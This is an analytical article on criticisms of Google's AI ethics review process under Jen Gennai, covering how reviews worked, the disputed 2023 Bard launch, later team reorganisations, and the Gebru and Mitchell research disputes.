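# Criticisms of Google's AI ethics reviews under Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team

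## How a project went through an AI Principles review

From 2018 to January 2024, a small Google team founded and led by Jen Gennai assessed the company's AI projects against the AI Principles, a public charter. Former employees, anonymous staff, journalists and academics have argued that these assessments were set aside when a launch was at stake, and that nobody outside the company could check them. Google has answered that the reviews changed some projects and held back others, and that responsible AI remains a top priority.

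### Project Maven and the charter

Google published the AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company supplied AI expertise to analyse drone footage. According to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Google then decided not to pursue the relationship and developed the Principles to explain how it would use AI in future. However, Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of work on the Principles to 2017, before the protest. Both accounts may be right if drafting was already under way when the petition came, in which case the protest would better explain when Google published the Principles than why it wrote them.

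The AI Principles set seven objectives and four exclusions. Google's AI was to benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, have privacy built into its design, be scientifically rigorous, and be available only for uses that fit the principles. Google would not design or deploy weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, or technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

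The first exclusion is weaker than it looks. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which makes the clause a weighing test and not a ban. The other three turn on phrases that somebody has to interpret, such as "principal purpose" in the case of weapons. Google acknowledged in December 2018 that the Principles were "intentionally high-level", to leave room for flexibility, and so a great deal depended on the people who applied them. (Google dropped the four exclusions in February 2025. The present text, which principles.design's *Google AI Principles* reproduces, has three broad headings on innovation, responsible development and collaboration.)

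Gennai helped both write and apply Google's AI Principles. She came from Google's Trust and Safety department, where she led user research and founded a team that tested products for fairness. Google's staff profile, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, credits her with co-authoring the Principles with a group of experts in 2017 and setting up the Responsible Innovation team the next year. The team began with about half a dozen full-time employees. She told HubSpot that they avoided calling themselves the "ethics" team because people differ on what is ethical and the name might imply that colleagues were behaving unethically. She also kept the team outside the product and engineering departments. In a 2019 talk, transcribed on VoiceTube, she said this gave the team a degree of objectivity because the people building a product would not be the only ones judging whether it was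 fair.

### The steps of a review

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, announced a formal review structure in December 2018, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews of AI*. Gennai's team handled daily operations and first assessments, senior experts from across Alphabet (Google's parent company) gave specialist advice, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google did not name the leaders or members of any of these groups, as 9to5Google noted at the time.

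Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated single page, has the plainest outline of the steps. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides prepared for a Japanese ministry that November, has a second version. Google notes in both that each review is unique and the outline is only high-level.

According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could request an AI Principles review of a new product, research paper, partnership or other idea, and the team also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for projects with heightened risk. Reviewers then identified which Principles applied.

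In Fox Business' *Former Google employee* (2024), a former employee described this stage as much less orderly. The employee said that submissions came in through an online form called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or "CHAOS", which sent no alerts. Reviewers reportedly had no deadline unless somebody specified that a launch was coming, and many lacked an AI or technical background. Google replied that the claims were old, reflected one former employee's view, and were inaccurate about how it launches AI products. The source was anonymous and plainly angry, so the details deserve some caution, but Google's reply did not specifically address the form or the deadlines.

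**Analysis.** Reviewers next estimated how much good and how much harm the project might do. In 2018 Google described this as assessing the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst cases. The team adopted a more formal framework four years later. In Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), the company treats risk as a product:

risk = magnitude of the harm × its likelihood and frequency

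On this measure, a severe but rare harm can rank the same as a mild one that happens constantly. Reviewers used the formula to estimate inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards. They worked from a taxonomy of harms that drew on academic research and earlier reviews. They also counted the harm of not launching. A tool that helps specialists diagnose disease may raise concerns about fairness or privacy, but patients lose its benefits if Google withholds it. Counting this harm is sensible, but it also gives product teams a ready argument for launching.

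The 2022 framework was meant partly to develop clearer standards of acceptable risk, which suggests that reviewers had worked for four years without firm ones. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that reviews changed for the worse in this period, from asking how a model might affect users to asking what business risk it posed to Google. The company did say that the new framework borrowed from its enterprise risk management. But its published definition of risk still concerns effects on people and their environment, and the employee's claim about how reviewers applied it has no second source.

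Because the Principles were so general, reviewers relied largely on earlier cases to make them specific. Google compared this to case law, and its fullest example is text-to-speech technology. A research group had written a paper on a system that could adapt to a new speaker's voice with far less data than usual. Reviewers saw that it could help people who had lost their voices, but also that it could be used for impersonation. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, they judged the paper acceptable because arbitrary recordings from the internet were not good enough to train the system, and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. Google did not plan to release the models.

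Several later text-to-speech projects went to senior executives, who set a company policy. Google wrote in 2020 that products could use the technology only with the user's consent and with on-device privacy and security measures, and that the models would stay closed because of the risk of deepfakes.

Reviewers consulted Google's specialists in privacy, security, human rights and machine learning fairness, as well as employee groups representing communities underrepresented in the technology industry. They sought outside advice only when they thought it necessary. For example, Google commissioned the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to carry out a human rights assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities in film and video.

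**Decision.** According to the single-page outline, the review team ordinarily decides "whether to pursue or not pursue the AI application under review." A council of senior executives decides cases that might affect several products. Google's 2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* lists three possible results: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval.

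Elsewhere Google described the reviewers' power in softer terms. In the annual report for the same year, it wrote that they provide "launch guidance", which may include approval, approval with recommendations, or "more holistic rework", and it did not mention refusal. In her 2019 talk, Gennai said that senior executives had the authority to approve or decline a launch. The difference matters because a product team can in principle disregard guidance but not a refusal. It became an issue in March 2023, when Google released its chatbot Bard.

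Reviewers could ask for technical tests, restrictions on release, or better documentation. When a Google researcher requested a review of a paper on five ways to fool a deepfake detector, the team approved publication but kept the researchers' model closed to keep people from using it to evade detectors. For a dataset on gender bias in translation, reviewers recommended a data card, a structured description of how the researchers had made and tested the dataset. Google said in 2020 that leadership signed off on the agreed changes, which then became part of the product's development plan.

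The two outlines differ on when the team adjusted the project. In the slides for the Japanese ministry, adjustment comes before the decision, so reviewers rule on the corrected project. The single page puts the decision first, so it matters a good deal whether anyone later checks that the team made the changes.

### Product teams, review bodies and the executive council

By 2021 the reviews had grown into what Google called a three-tiered structure. The first tier was the product teams, which had their own experts in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety. The second was a set of dedicated review bodies: Gennai's central team, committees for product areas such as Cloud and consumer hardware, a Health Ethics Committee created in 2020, and a Privacy Advisory Council.

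The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) was the highest level of review. Google described it as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives who handled escalated cases, set precedents and made policy across product areas. Including executives responsible for Google's products and business gave the council the authority to stop a project, but it also meant that people with commercial duties made the final decisions.

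Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had its own review committees. One examined products in development, measured the opportunities and harms under each Principle, and produced a plan for bringing the product into line. A second reviewed early-stage deals for custom AI systems and had the strictest published voting rule. Its four members, senior executives from different functions, had to agree on every decision. Any one of them could block an approval, although the committee could escalate a case. Google published no comparable voting rule for the central team or the ATRC.

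### Which projects had to enter

All of this applied only to projects that entered the process. Two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers and Google Cloud's process for customer deals and product releases (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023, reprinted in Insurance Journal). Research in delicate areas such as biometrics or children also had to pass a "sensitive topics" review, but other projects did not necessarily receive an ethics review.

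Google's documents largely support the two anonymous employees' accounts, which would be thin evidence on their own. In its 2021 report, Google wrote that all employees "are encouraged to engage with" the AI Principles review process. It did not describe this review as universal, although it wrote in the same passage that the Privacy Advisory Council "reviews all projects" for potential privacy concerns, whether or not they involve AI. In the 2022 blog post, Google still wrote that teams "can request" an AI Principles review before launch.

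It is less clear how much freedom product teams had once the central team took an interest. Tulsee Doshi, who worked on fairness and responsible AI at Google, briefed journalists in 2020, and Synced's *A Look at Google's Efforts to Earn Public Trust Through ML Fairness* (2020) reports that product teams took ownership of "whether and how" to run any AI Principles process, which would give them wide discretion. The slides from the following month describe a narrower role, in which product areas owned processes "unique to their needs" and received guidance from the central team. Synced may have paraphrased loosely. Google also said in 2020 that some of the high-risk projects its reviewers found "should require a formal review", so the central team did not rely only on product teams to volunteer their projects.

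Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an exception to voluntary review. In 2021, more than a year before Bard, the ATRC decided that research on them could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. By the end of 2023 the company had gone further. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states that it conducts AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects. The criticism that reviews were voluntary is therefore well supported for most ordinary products up to early 2023, but much weaker for generative AI.

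Where teams can choose whether to ask for a review, the projects that most need one may avoid it. A team that already worries about bias will ask, but a team that is late or suspects reviewers would find a problem has reason not to. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that ethical AI work means being hired to say that something is not ready, "and so you are slowing down the process." The anonymous source in Fox Business said that promotion at Google depended on launching products, and that teams could refuse when reviewers asked them to run tests.

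Gennai argued for the reviews in 2019, though not in reply to these critics, by saying that a company does not want to discover an ethical problem late in a product's development. She accepted that the reviews might slow some work down and argued that Google should reward people for taking the time. Google made a financial argument in 2022, writing that early attention to responsible practices can save engineers from having to refit a technology when a problem emerges after launch, but it did not estimate the savings.

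Some teams evidently agreed, since groups working on Assistant, Ads, YouTube and Search all requested reviews in 2022. Voluntary review therefore did reach Google's largest products. But the argument concerns the whole company's interests, and a manager with a launch date has to accept the delay now, while somebody else may have to deal with a later failure. If the benefits of early review do outweigh the delay, that is a reason to require it of every team, as Google already did for privacy.

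## Who decided whether a product launched

Google's product teams could launch many products without an AI Principles review, but large language models required one, so the Bard chatbot had to be reviewed. In March 2023 two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended against releasing it, and Google released it the same month. Accounts from Gennai, anonymous colleagues and Google's own documents differ on who had the authority to make that decision.

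### From the 2021 ruling to the "code red"

The requirement came from the ATRC's 2021 ruling on large language models. The version Google published did not specify what made a review "full" or what should happen if the reviewers objected.

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times for an April 2023 report, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google later let the public try another model, LaMDA, through AI Test Kitchen, a site for experimental applications. LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the time of Google's 2022 report.

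OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December Google's leaders had declared a "code red", according to a Bloomberg report of 20 April 2023 that Insurance Journal reprinted. Bloomberg drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Employees said the leaders had decided that the public might forgive new products' shortcomings if Google called them "experiments". Gennai later used the same word to defend her handling of Bard.

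Around this time Kent Walker, who had announced the review structure in 2018, met research and safety executives on the ATRC and told them that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Gennai attended, and in a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she described the meeting to her staff as "Kent talking at the A.T.R.C. execs". She said Walker called the work "the company priority", asked for the executives' concerns, said "Let's get in line." and told them to fast-track AI projects. According to her, some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

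The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her team, but weaker evidence of what Walker said, because she was retelling the meeting and may have made his words sound more forceful. Even if he put it more mildly, one of Google's most senior executives was pressing for faster launches with the same council that had made reviews of language models compulsory.

Gennai passed some of this pressure on to her team. At a December meeting, possibly the one on the recording, she suggested that faster releases might require compromises. Google scores products in several categories to measure whether they are ready for the public. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent in some, such as child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, a lower score could be enough for a launch. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said.

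Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the fairness score, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that one answer in five would be biased. It also did not report what Bard scored or whether Google formally adopted the lower threshold. Any company that launches a chatbot probably has to accept an imperfect score on bias, but the reason Gennai gave, the pace of releases, is troubling. In Bloomberg's account, she offered no evidence that the remaining bias would do little harm.

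### Three accounts of the Bard evaluation

Gennai's team had already documented that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable mass harassment online. Employees who tested Bard before its release quickly ran into false information. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

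These were informal complaints. The formal objection came in March, when two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation. The accounts of what followed differ:

| | New York Times sources | Bloomberg sources | Gennai |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers concluded | Bard was not ready, and Google should block its release | Bard was not ready because it could cause harm | Reviewers had no role in advising whether to proceed with an experiment |
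| What Gennai did | Removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | Overruled the evaluation | Corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks and escalated the result |
| Who approved the launch | Not stated | Not stated | Senior leaders in product, research and business |

The Times attributed its version to two people familiar with the process, and Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter without saying how many. The same people may have spoken to both, so the second report does not necessarily corroborate the first. Gennai answered on the record, but she was defending her own conduct.

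In all three accounts, Gennai intervened after her team evaluated Bard, and Google launched it soon afterwards. In the statements the two outlets printed, she did not expressly confirm that the reviewers had advised against release. However, she argued that giving such advice was not their job, which makes little sense unless they had given it. We can therefore be fairly confident that the reviewers recommended blocking Bard and that Gennai did not endorse their recommendation.

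It is much less clear whether she made the risks look smaller. She told the Times that she "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration", which appears to contradict the claim that she played them down. But they could both be true, because someone can add risks to a list while lowering the rating of the worst ones. For example, under Google's formula, a reviewer who assumed that only a limited group would use Bard would estimate a lower frequency of harm, and so a lower risk, than one who assumed a general release. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle this, but Google has published neither.

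It matters more whether the leaders who approved the launch knew that two reviewers wanted to stop it. Gennai told Bloomberg that she escalated "the resulting analysis", which suggests the version she had revised. Neither she nor Google is reported to have said that the leaders also saw the original recommendation. If they did not see it, the escalation is a poor answer to the criticism, because the people with the final say lacked the most important advice.

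Gennai did not name the group that made the decision, but her description closely matches the membership of the ATRC, which had already ruled on language models. This suggests, but does not establish, that the ATRC approved Bard a few months after Walker had urged it to get in line.

According to Gennai, the leaders approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. The company told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates about chatbots. On this account, the objections narrowed the release but did not prevent it.

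### What Google's published process allowed

Gennai's claim that senior leaders made the decision about Bard is credible. Under Google's single-page outline, reviewers decide, except that senior executives handle projects that might affect several products. Bard fits that exception well because Google said when it launched Bard that it would soon build generative AI into its search engine. The 2022 report's softer phrase, "launch guidance", also fits her account.

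Her claim about experiments has less support. The ATRC's ruling, as Google published it, covered the launch of any large language model and had no exemption for experimental ones. AI Test Kitchen was explicitly a place for experiments, and Google cited its launch as one that needed multiple reviews. Google may have had an internal rule that reviewers of experiments should only list risks, but neither outlet quoted her citing one.

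Reviewers can also advise on a launch without deciding it. Even if only executives could approve Bard, they could still have read that two reviewers opposed it. Launch guidance is of little use if it omits the reviewers' view on whether to launch.

Gennai has a reasonable defense. She led the team and had helped write the AI Principles, and the head of a team ordinarily revises what its members submit. The two reviewers may also have been wrong about Bard. Google never promised individual reviewers on the central team the veto that each member of Google Cloud's deal committee had. If Gennai thought her staff had misunderstood the launch, correcting the document was part of her job, but she could also have recorded their disagreement.

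Google formally complied with the 2021 ruling, because Bard had a review before it launched. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, published in January 2024, credits the Responsible Innovation team with prompting Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human, so that users would be less likely to mistake it for a person. The Bard case suggests that reviewers could influence a product but could not stop a launch that senior leaders wanted.

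### Whether ethics should outrank growth

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who became president of the Signal Foundation, thinks this limit defeats the purpose of a review. She told Bloomberg that "AI ethics has taken a back seat", and that it will not ultimately work unless a company lets it "take precedence over profit and growth". Her objection concerns the structure more than Gennai herself, because even if a different director had forwarded the recommendation unchanged, the same executives could still have rejected it.

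Taken literally, her standard is very demanding. Google's charter called for weighing benefits against risks, and a reviewer with an absolute veto might block useful products over minor harms. But a weaker version of her argument seems right. People who weigh the harms and also answer for the company's competitive position have a reason to find the harms acceptable. Nothing in the published process corrected for this in Bard's case.

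Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had carried out sufficient safety checks on its new generative AI products and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Some had long wanted Google to release new technology to the public as soon as possible, so that feedback could improve it. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" coming out of the code red.

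These views deserve some weight, since Bloomberg's other sources were mostly critics and a staged release reveals problems that internal tests miss. But being safer than a rival is a low standard if the rival also launched in a hurry, and Bloomberg reported no test results to support the comparison. Releasing a product to get feedback is also easier to justify when users can easily notice its mistakes than when they might follow bad diving advice.

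Staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products told Bloomberg that they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Ethics employees said that speaking up had become futile. In January 2023, two months before the Bard evaluation, Google laid off at least three members of the team working on responsible AI, including its head of governance and programs. Google replied that it was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

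### The move into compliance and the 2024 split

The team sat outside product and engineering, which protected reviewers from one source of pressure, but they still reported to superiors within Google. In 2022 Google moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division. Google said the move would bring "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and reflected the growing maturity of its approach.

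Some members of the team feared that it would shift their work from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google, Wired reported. The two aims often coincide, because a product that hurts people can also bring lawsuits and fines. But Google can protect itself without preventing harms that are legal or hard to trace to the company, such as emotional attachment to a chatbot, one of the risks that Gennai's team had documented.

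Google's later documents give some support to the fear that compliance would displace ethics. In its 2023 report, Google wrote that it was increasingly integrating AI reviews into its enterprise risk management, and that its pre-launch process checked early designs against legal requirements, emerging legislation, standards and the AI Principles. Legal compliance had become a larger part of the work. But the report also lists stereotypes, misinformation and other harms to people among the things reviewers assessed, so it does not show that ethics had been displaced.

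Another weakness of the reporting line was that Walker, who conveyed the chief executive's priority to the ATRC, also oversaw the people who assessed the risks. He ran global affairs, the division that contained the compliance office. No outlet has reported that he intervened in the Bard evaluation, but this arrangement could influence reviewers without any intervention because they know what the head of their division wants.

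In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left her role, according to four people who spoke to Wired. Her LinkedIn profile then listed her as an adviser on AI ethics and compliance at Google, which the sources took as a sign that she would soon leave the company. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist, left for Salesforce the same month. Gennai did not respond to Wired's calls for comment. Wired gave no reason for Gennai's exit, which came ten months after the Bard launch, so there is no good basis for attributing it to the dispute.

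Google then divided the team of about 30. Brian Gabriel, a company spokesperson, said 10 percent would stay where they were and 90 percent would move to trust and safety, a department in global affairs that fights abuse of Google's services. That would leave about three people in place. The sources knew of no layoffs.

Gabriel said the change put the team "at the center of our well-established trust and safety efforts", which were already part of Google's product reviews, and would help the company "strengthen and scale" its work. This benefit is plausible, because a small team that waits for requests can miss projects that a department involved in ordinary product reviews would see. However, Gabriel declined to say how Google would handle AI Principles reviews in future, and some of Wired's sources said nobody had told them either. Google had reported more than 500 such reviews for 2023,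 but it did not publicly explain who would take them over when it reorganised the team that ran them.

### Who reviews launches in 2026

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, with its main AI research team to form Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council handled ethics reviews of Gemini, the family of Google's most advanced models that replaced Bard's earlier ones, according to a December 2023 technical paper cited by Wired. Reviewers inside the laboratory can probably see a model earlier and understand it better, but they also belong to the organisation that builds it, the arrangement Gennai had tried to avoid in 2018.

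In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it would bring the teams that build models together in Google DeepMind. It moved some responsibility teams there and others to trust and safety.

Google also became more open about who makes the decision. In its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), it wrote that "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI assess test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision". This removes much of the ambiguity that surrounded Bard by making clear that executives decide, although staff might still test a product and recommend changes.

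Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes separate review processes for models and for the products built on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Products go through centralised expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of application. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, but does not approve individual launches. Google does not mention the ATRC or the Responsibility and Safety Council in its description of these forums, so it is unclear whether they still exist under other names.

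This system is more comprehensive than the one Gennai ran. Google now describes expert review as a routine part of its AI launches, whereas most product teams once had to ask for it. The change is less encouraging for independence, because the forum that approves a model belongs to the laboratory that made it. Google does not explain in its description what happens when an expert reviewer objects.

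The reporting line became an issue again in August 2026. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reported that Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal had obtained an internal email announcing the team's move. According to the email, Google would put DeepMind's AI responsibility unit of roughly 90 people under global affairs, which runs lobbying and public policy. The unit tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September.

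Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Gennai's team made a very similar complaint about independence in 2022. The complaint about access is newer, and it points to a trade-off. Reviewers inside the laboratory can see the models but work for the people who want to launch them, while reviewers in global affairs are further from the developers and closer to the company's lobbyists. If the Launch Review forum stays in Google DeepMind, the people who test for some of the worst risks will work in a different division from the people who approve the release. The testers' influence will then depend heavily on whether their findings reach the forum unedited.

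## The Ethical AI team and the control of critical research

More than two years before Bard, Google researchers accused the company of suppressing critical findings in research papers. The dispute ended with the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, Google's best-known AI ethics researchers. Gebru and Mitchell worked in a different division from Gennai, under different executives, so the episode is not direct evidence against her team's reviews.

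### Two teams with similar names

Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, a group of 12 in Google's research division, according to *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), a Reuters report of 23 December 2020 reprinted by Business Recorder. The team published studies of the harm AI can do. Product employees sometimes asked for its advice, but the AI Principles review, as Google publicly outlined it, gave the team no vote on launches.

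Gennai's team, in global affairs, assessed particular projects. Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*, an undated speaker profile, calls her earlier fairness team in Trust and Safety the "Ethical ML team", which is easily confused with the Ethical AI team. In 2021 Google gave a third name, Responsible AI, to a set of research groups that included Gebru and Mitchell's old team.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

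In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues inside and outside Google wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. They argued that these models carry racial, gender and Western biases and require computing that produces outsize carbon emissions. The subject was commercially awkward because Google used such models in almost every English search query, as Schwab (2021) pointed out in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*.

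Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the best evidence of what happened next, in two emails. Gebru wrote one to colleagues shortly before she left, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, wrote the other to staff just afterwards.

Dean and Gebru disagree about how much notice Google had. According to Dean, the authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. Somebody then approved it for submission without waiting for the reviewers, so by his account Google had approved the paper before it objected. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment. She had also told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing, and in two months they had only asked her for updates. Both accounts may be accurate, since telling the policy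 staff about a paper early is not the same as formally submitting it.

In November, Gebru's manager's manager, whom she did not name, called her to a meeting with about two hours' notice and told her that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by the 27th. Dean wrote that he and "Megan" had made the decision, evidently meaning Megan Kacholia, the executive who oversaw the team. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, for Bloomberg, that Google's executives had demanded that Gebru either retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, but her email mentions only retraction.

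Gebru asked who had objected, what exactly was wrong and whether she could change it. Eventually she learned that her manager could read her a "privileged and confidential" document, but that she could not know who had contributed to it. She wrote a detailed reply and, by her account, received only the same order again.

Dean gave staff two main reasons for the decision. He said that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed the environmental impact of large models without considering later research on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. Any academic reviewer might make these objections. Google's order to retract the paper is much harder to defend, because authors can usually meet such objections by adding the missing studies, and Dean did not explain why Google had not asked for a revision instead.

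Gebru responded with conditions for staying, including that Google give her the names of everyone Dean and Kacholia had consulted and the exact feedback. Dean wrote that if Google refused, she would leave and "work on an end date". She also emailed an internal list for women and allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". On 2 December she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Google said that she had resigned.

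According to Reuters, Google said it had "accepted and expedited" Gebru's resignation. Even by that account, she had offered to agree on a date and Google chose an immediate one. Google also reportedly called her email to colleagues "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", a complaint it would hardly have needed to make if she had simply resigned. "Fired" seems closer to what happened, although her ultimatum made it easier for Google to describe her exit as a resignation.

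Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, later disputed Dean's claim that paper reviews drew on a wide range of researchers, social scientists and ethicists. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) contains the resignation letters in which Hanna and Baker explained why they were leaving to join Gebru's new research institute. Hanna, one of only a handful of social scientists on staff, called Dean's claim "laughable". Hanna also cited an article by the organisers of the Google Walkout, an employee protest, which found that Google approved nearly half of papers within a day or less of their deadline. Hanna was not a neutral witness and the figure came from activists, but Google had the records to refute it and, according to Hanna, did not respond. If the figure is right, Google enforced its two-week rule selectively.

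Google kept its name off the paper, but the paper still appeared at a conference in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious disguise for Mitchell. Dean had counted five Google employees among the original authors, so some of them had removed their names.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell publicly blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's exit. She then used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of its network in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Google said an investigation had found that she violated its code of conduct and security policies by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". The New York Times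 described the act more mildly in an April 2023 article reprinted by Communications Today, reporting that Google had accused her of a violation after she saved some work emails to a personal Google Drive account.

The Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, had said at the time of the lockout that it was "concerned" Google was retaliating against her. Google could have been retaliating even if she had committed a real breach. Mitchell's own account of the search supports part of Google's, and many employers would discipline somebody who copied colleagues' private data. But in the statement Kahn quotes, Google did not identify the documents, so it is hard to judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

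### The sensitive topics review

Google had tightened its control over research papers before the dispute with Gebru. Its standard review already checked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Three employees told Reuters that Google added the sensitive topics review in June 2020. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. An internal list contained dozens of other subjects, including China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

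Some of these subjects need care. Software that sorts people by political affiliation, for example, could help a government persecute them. But publishing research on bias in Google's services is most likely to hurt Google. One internal page justified the policy by pointing to projects that raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". It is a mistake to combine ethical and reputational issues in a single check. A study that exposes a fault in a Google product may help the people who use it and embarrass the company, and public relations staff have a reason to give more weight to the embarrassment.

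Reuters found three papers whose authors Google had asked to avoid casting its technology in a negative light:

- **Recommendation systems.** In the summer of 2020 a senior manager told the authors of a study on systems like YouTube's to "take great care to strike a positive tone", while adding that they need not hide from "the real challenges". The authors removed every reference to Google products. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also omits credit to Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine.
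- **Translation.** According to one source, reviewers asked the authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The final text says that the authors used the product and, in a separate sentence, that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations".
- **Memorised data.** Researchers showed that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel, from the material used to develop it. After more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, the authors cut a passage on how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Google published the finding itself.

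Mitchell, who still worked at Google then, told Reuters that if the company blocked appropriate research on grounds that were "not in line with high-quality peer review", it was "getting into a serious problem of censorship". Three other staff researchers shared her concern that Google was starting to interfere with studies of potential harms.

Her standard fits the first case well, because the final text reverses what the draft emphasized about the subject of the study. The second case rests on a single source, and readers could still learn that the translations contained errors. Her standard seems too strict for the third case, because computer scientists are not the best judges of copyright law and few companies would want their employees to publish an opinion that the company might be breaking it.

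Google declined to comment to Reuters. Dean had said separately that Google's researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That is good evidence against a general ban on critical work, but it does not show how many authors softened their conclusions to pass review.

### How much of this was Gennai's responsibility

Research management made the decisions about Gebru's paper. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia made the final decision, and neither he nor Gebru mentioned Gennai or an AI Principles review in their emails. Dean wrote that a "cross functional team" had reviewed the paper. Someone from Gennai's team may have been a member, but neither email contains evidence of that. Reuters could not determine whether the paper went through the sensitive topics review.

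Responsibility for that review is less clear. In its 2020 account, Reuters mentioned the legal, policy and public relations teams. Bloomberg reported in April 2023, in an article reprinted by Insurance Journal, that Gennai's team conducted a mandatory "sensitive topics" review of research on biometrics, identity features or children. The shared name and overlapping subjects suggest that this was the same process. But her team may have taken it over later, in which case she would bear no responsibility for how it worked in 2020. Even if her team ran it from the start, the instruction to sound positive came from a senior manager whom Reuters did not name.

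The paper reviews that Google credited to Gennai's team were different. In the work on deepfake detectors, reviewers kept a model closed, which limits what outsiders can do with a system but leaves the authors free to describe its faults. Google chose that example for its own report, so it may not be typical.

The critics' case against Gennai over the events of 2020 and 2021 is therefore weak, and much weaker than their case over Bard. They have a better argument against Google as a whole. An employee on her team who watched Google force out two prominent researchers would have had reason to hesitate before opposing a launch. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the departures were a significant turning point, and Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher, called the aftermath "a scary time".

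### The reforms of 2021

On 18 February 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put the Ethical AI team and several other fairness groups under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. A person familiar with the change told Grant and Bass that Kacholia would no longer oversee them. Croak had moderated a meeting between the two executives and angry researchers a few days after Gebru left. In a video about her appointment, she acknowledged "quite a lot of conflict" in the field over whose definition of fairness to use, and said she wanted people to have that conversation "in a more diplomatic way".

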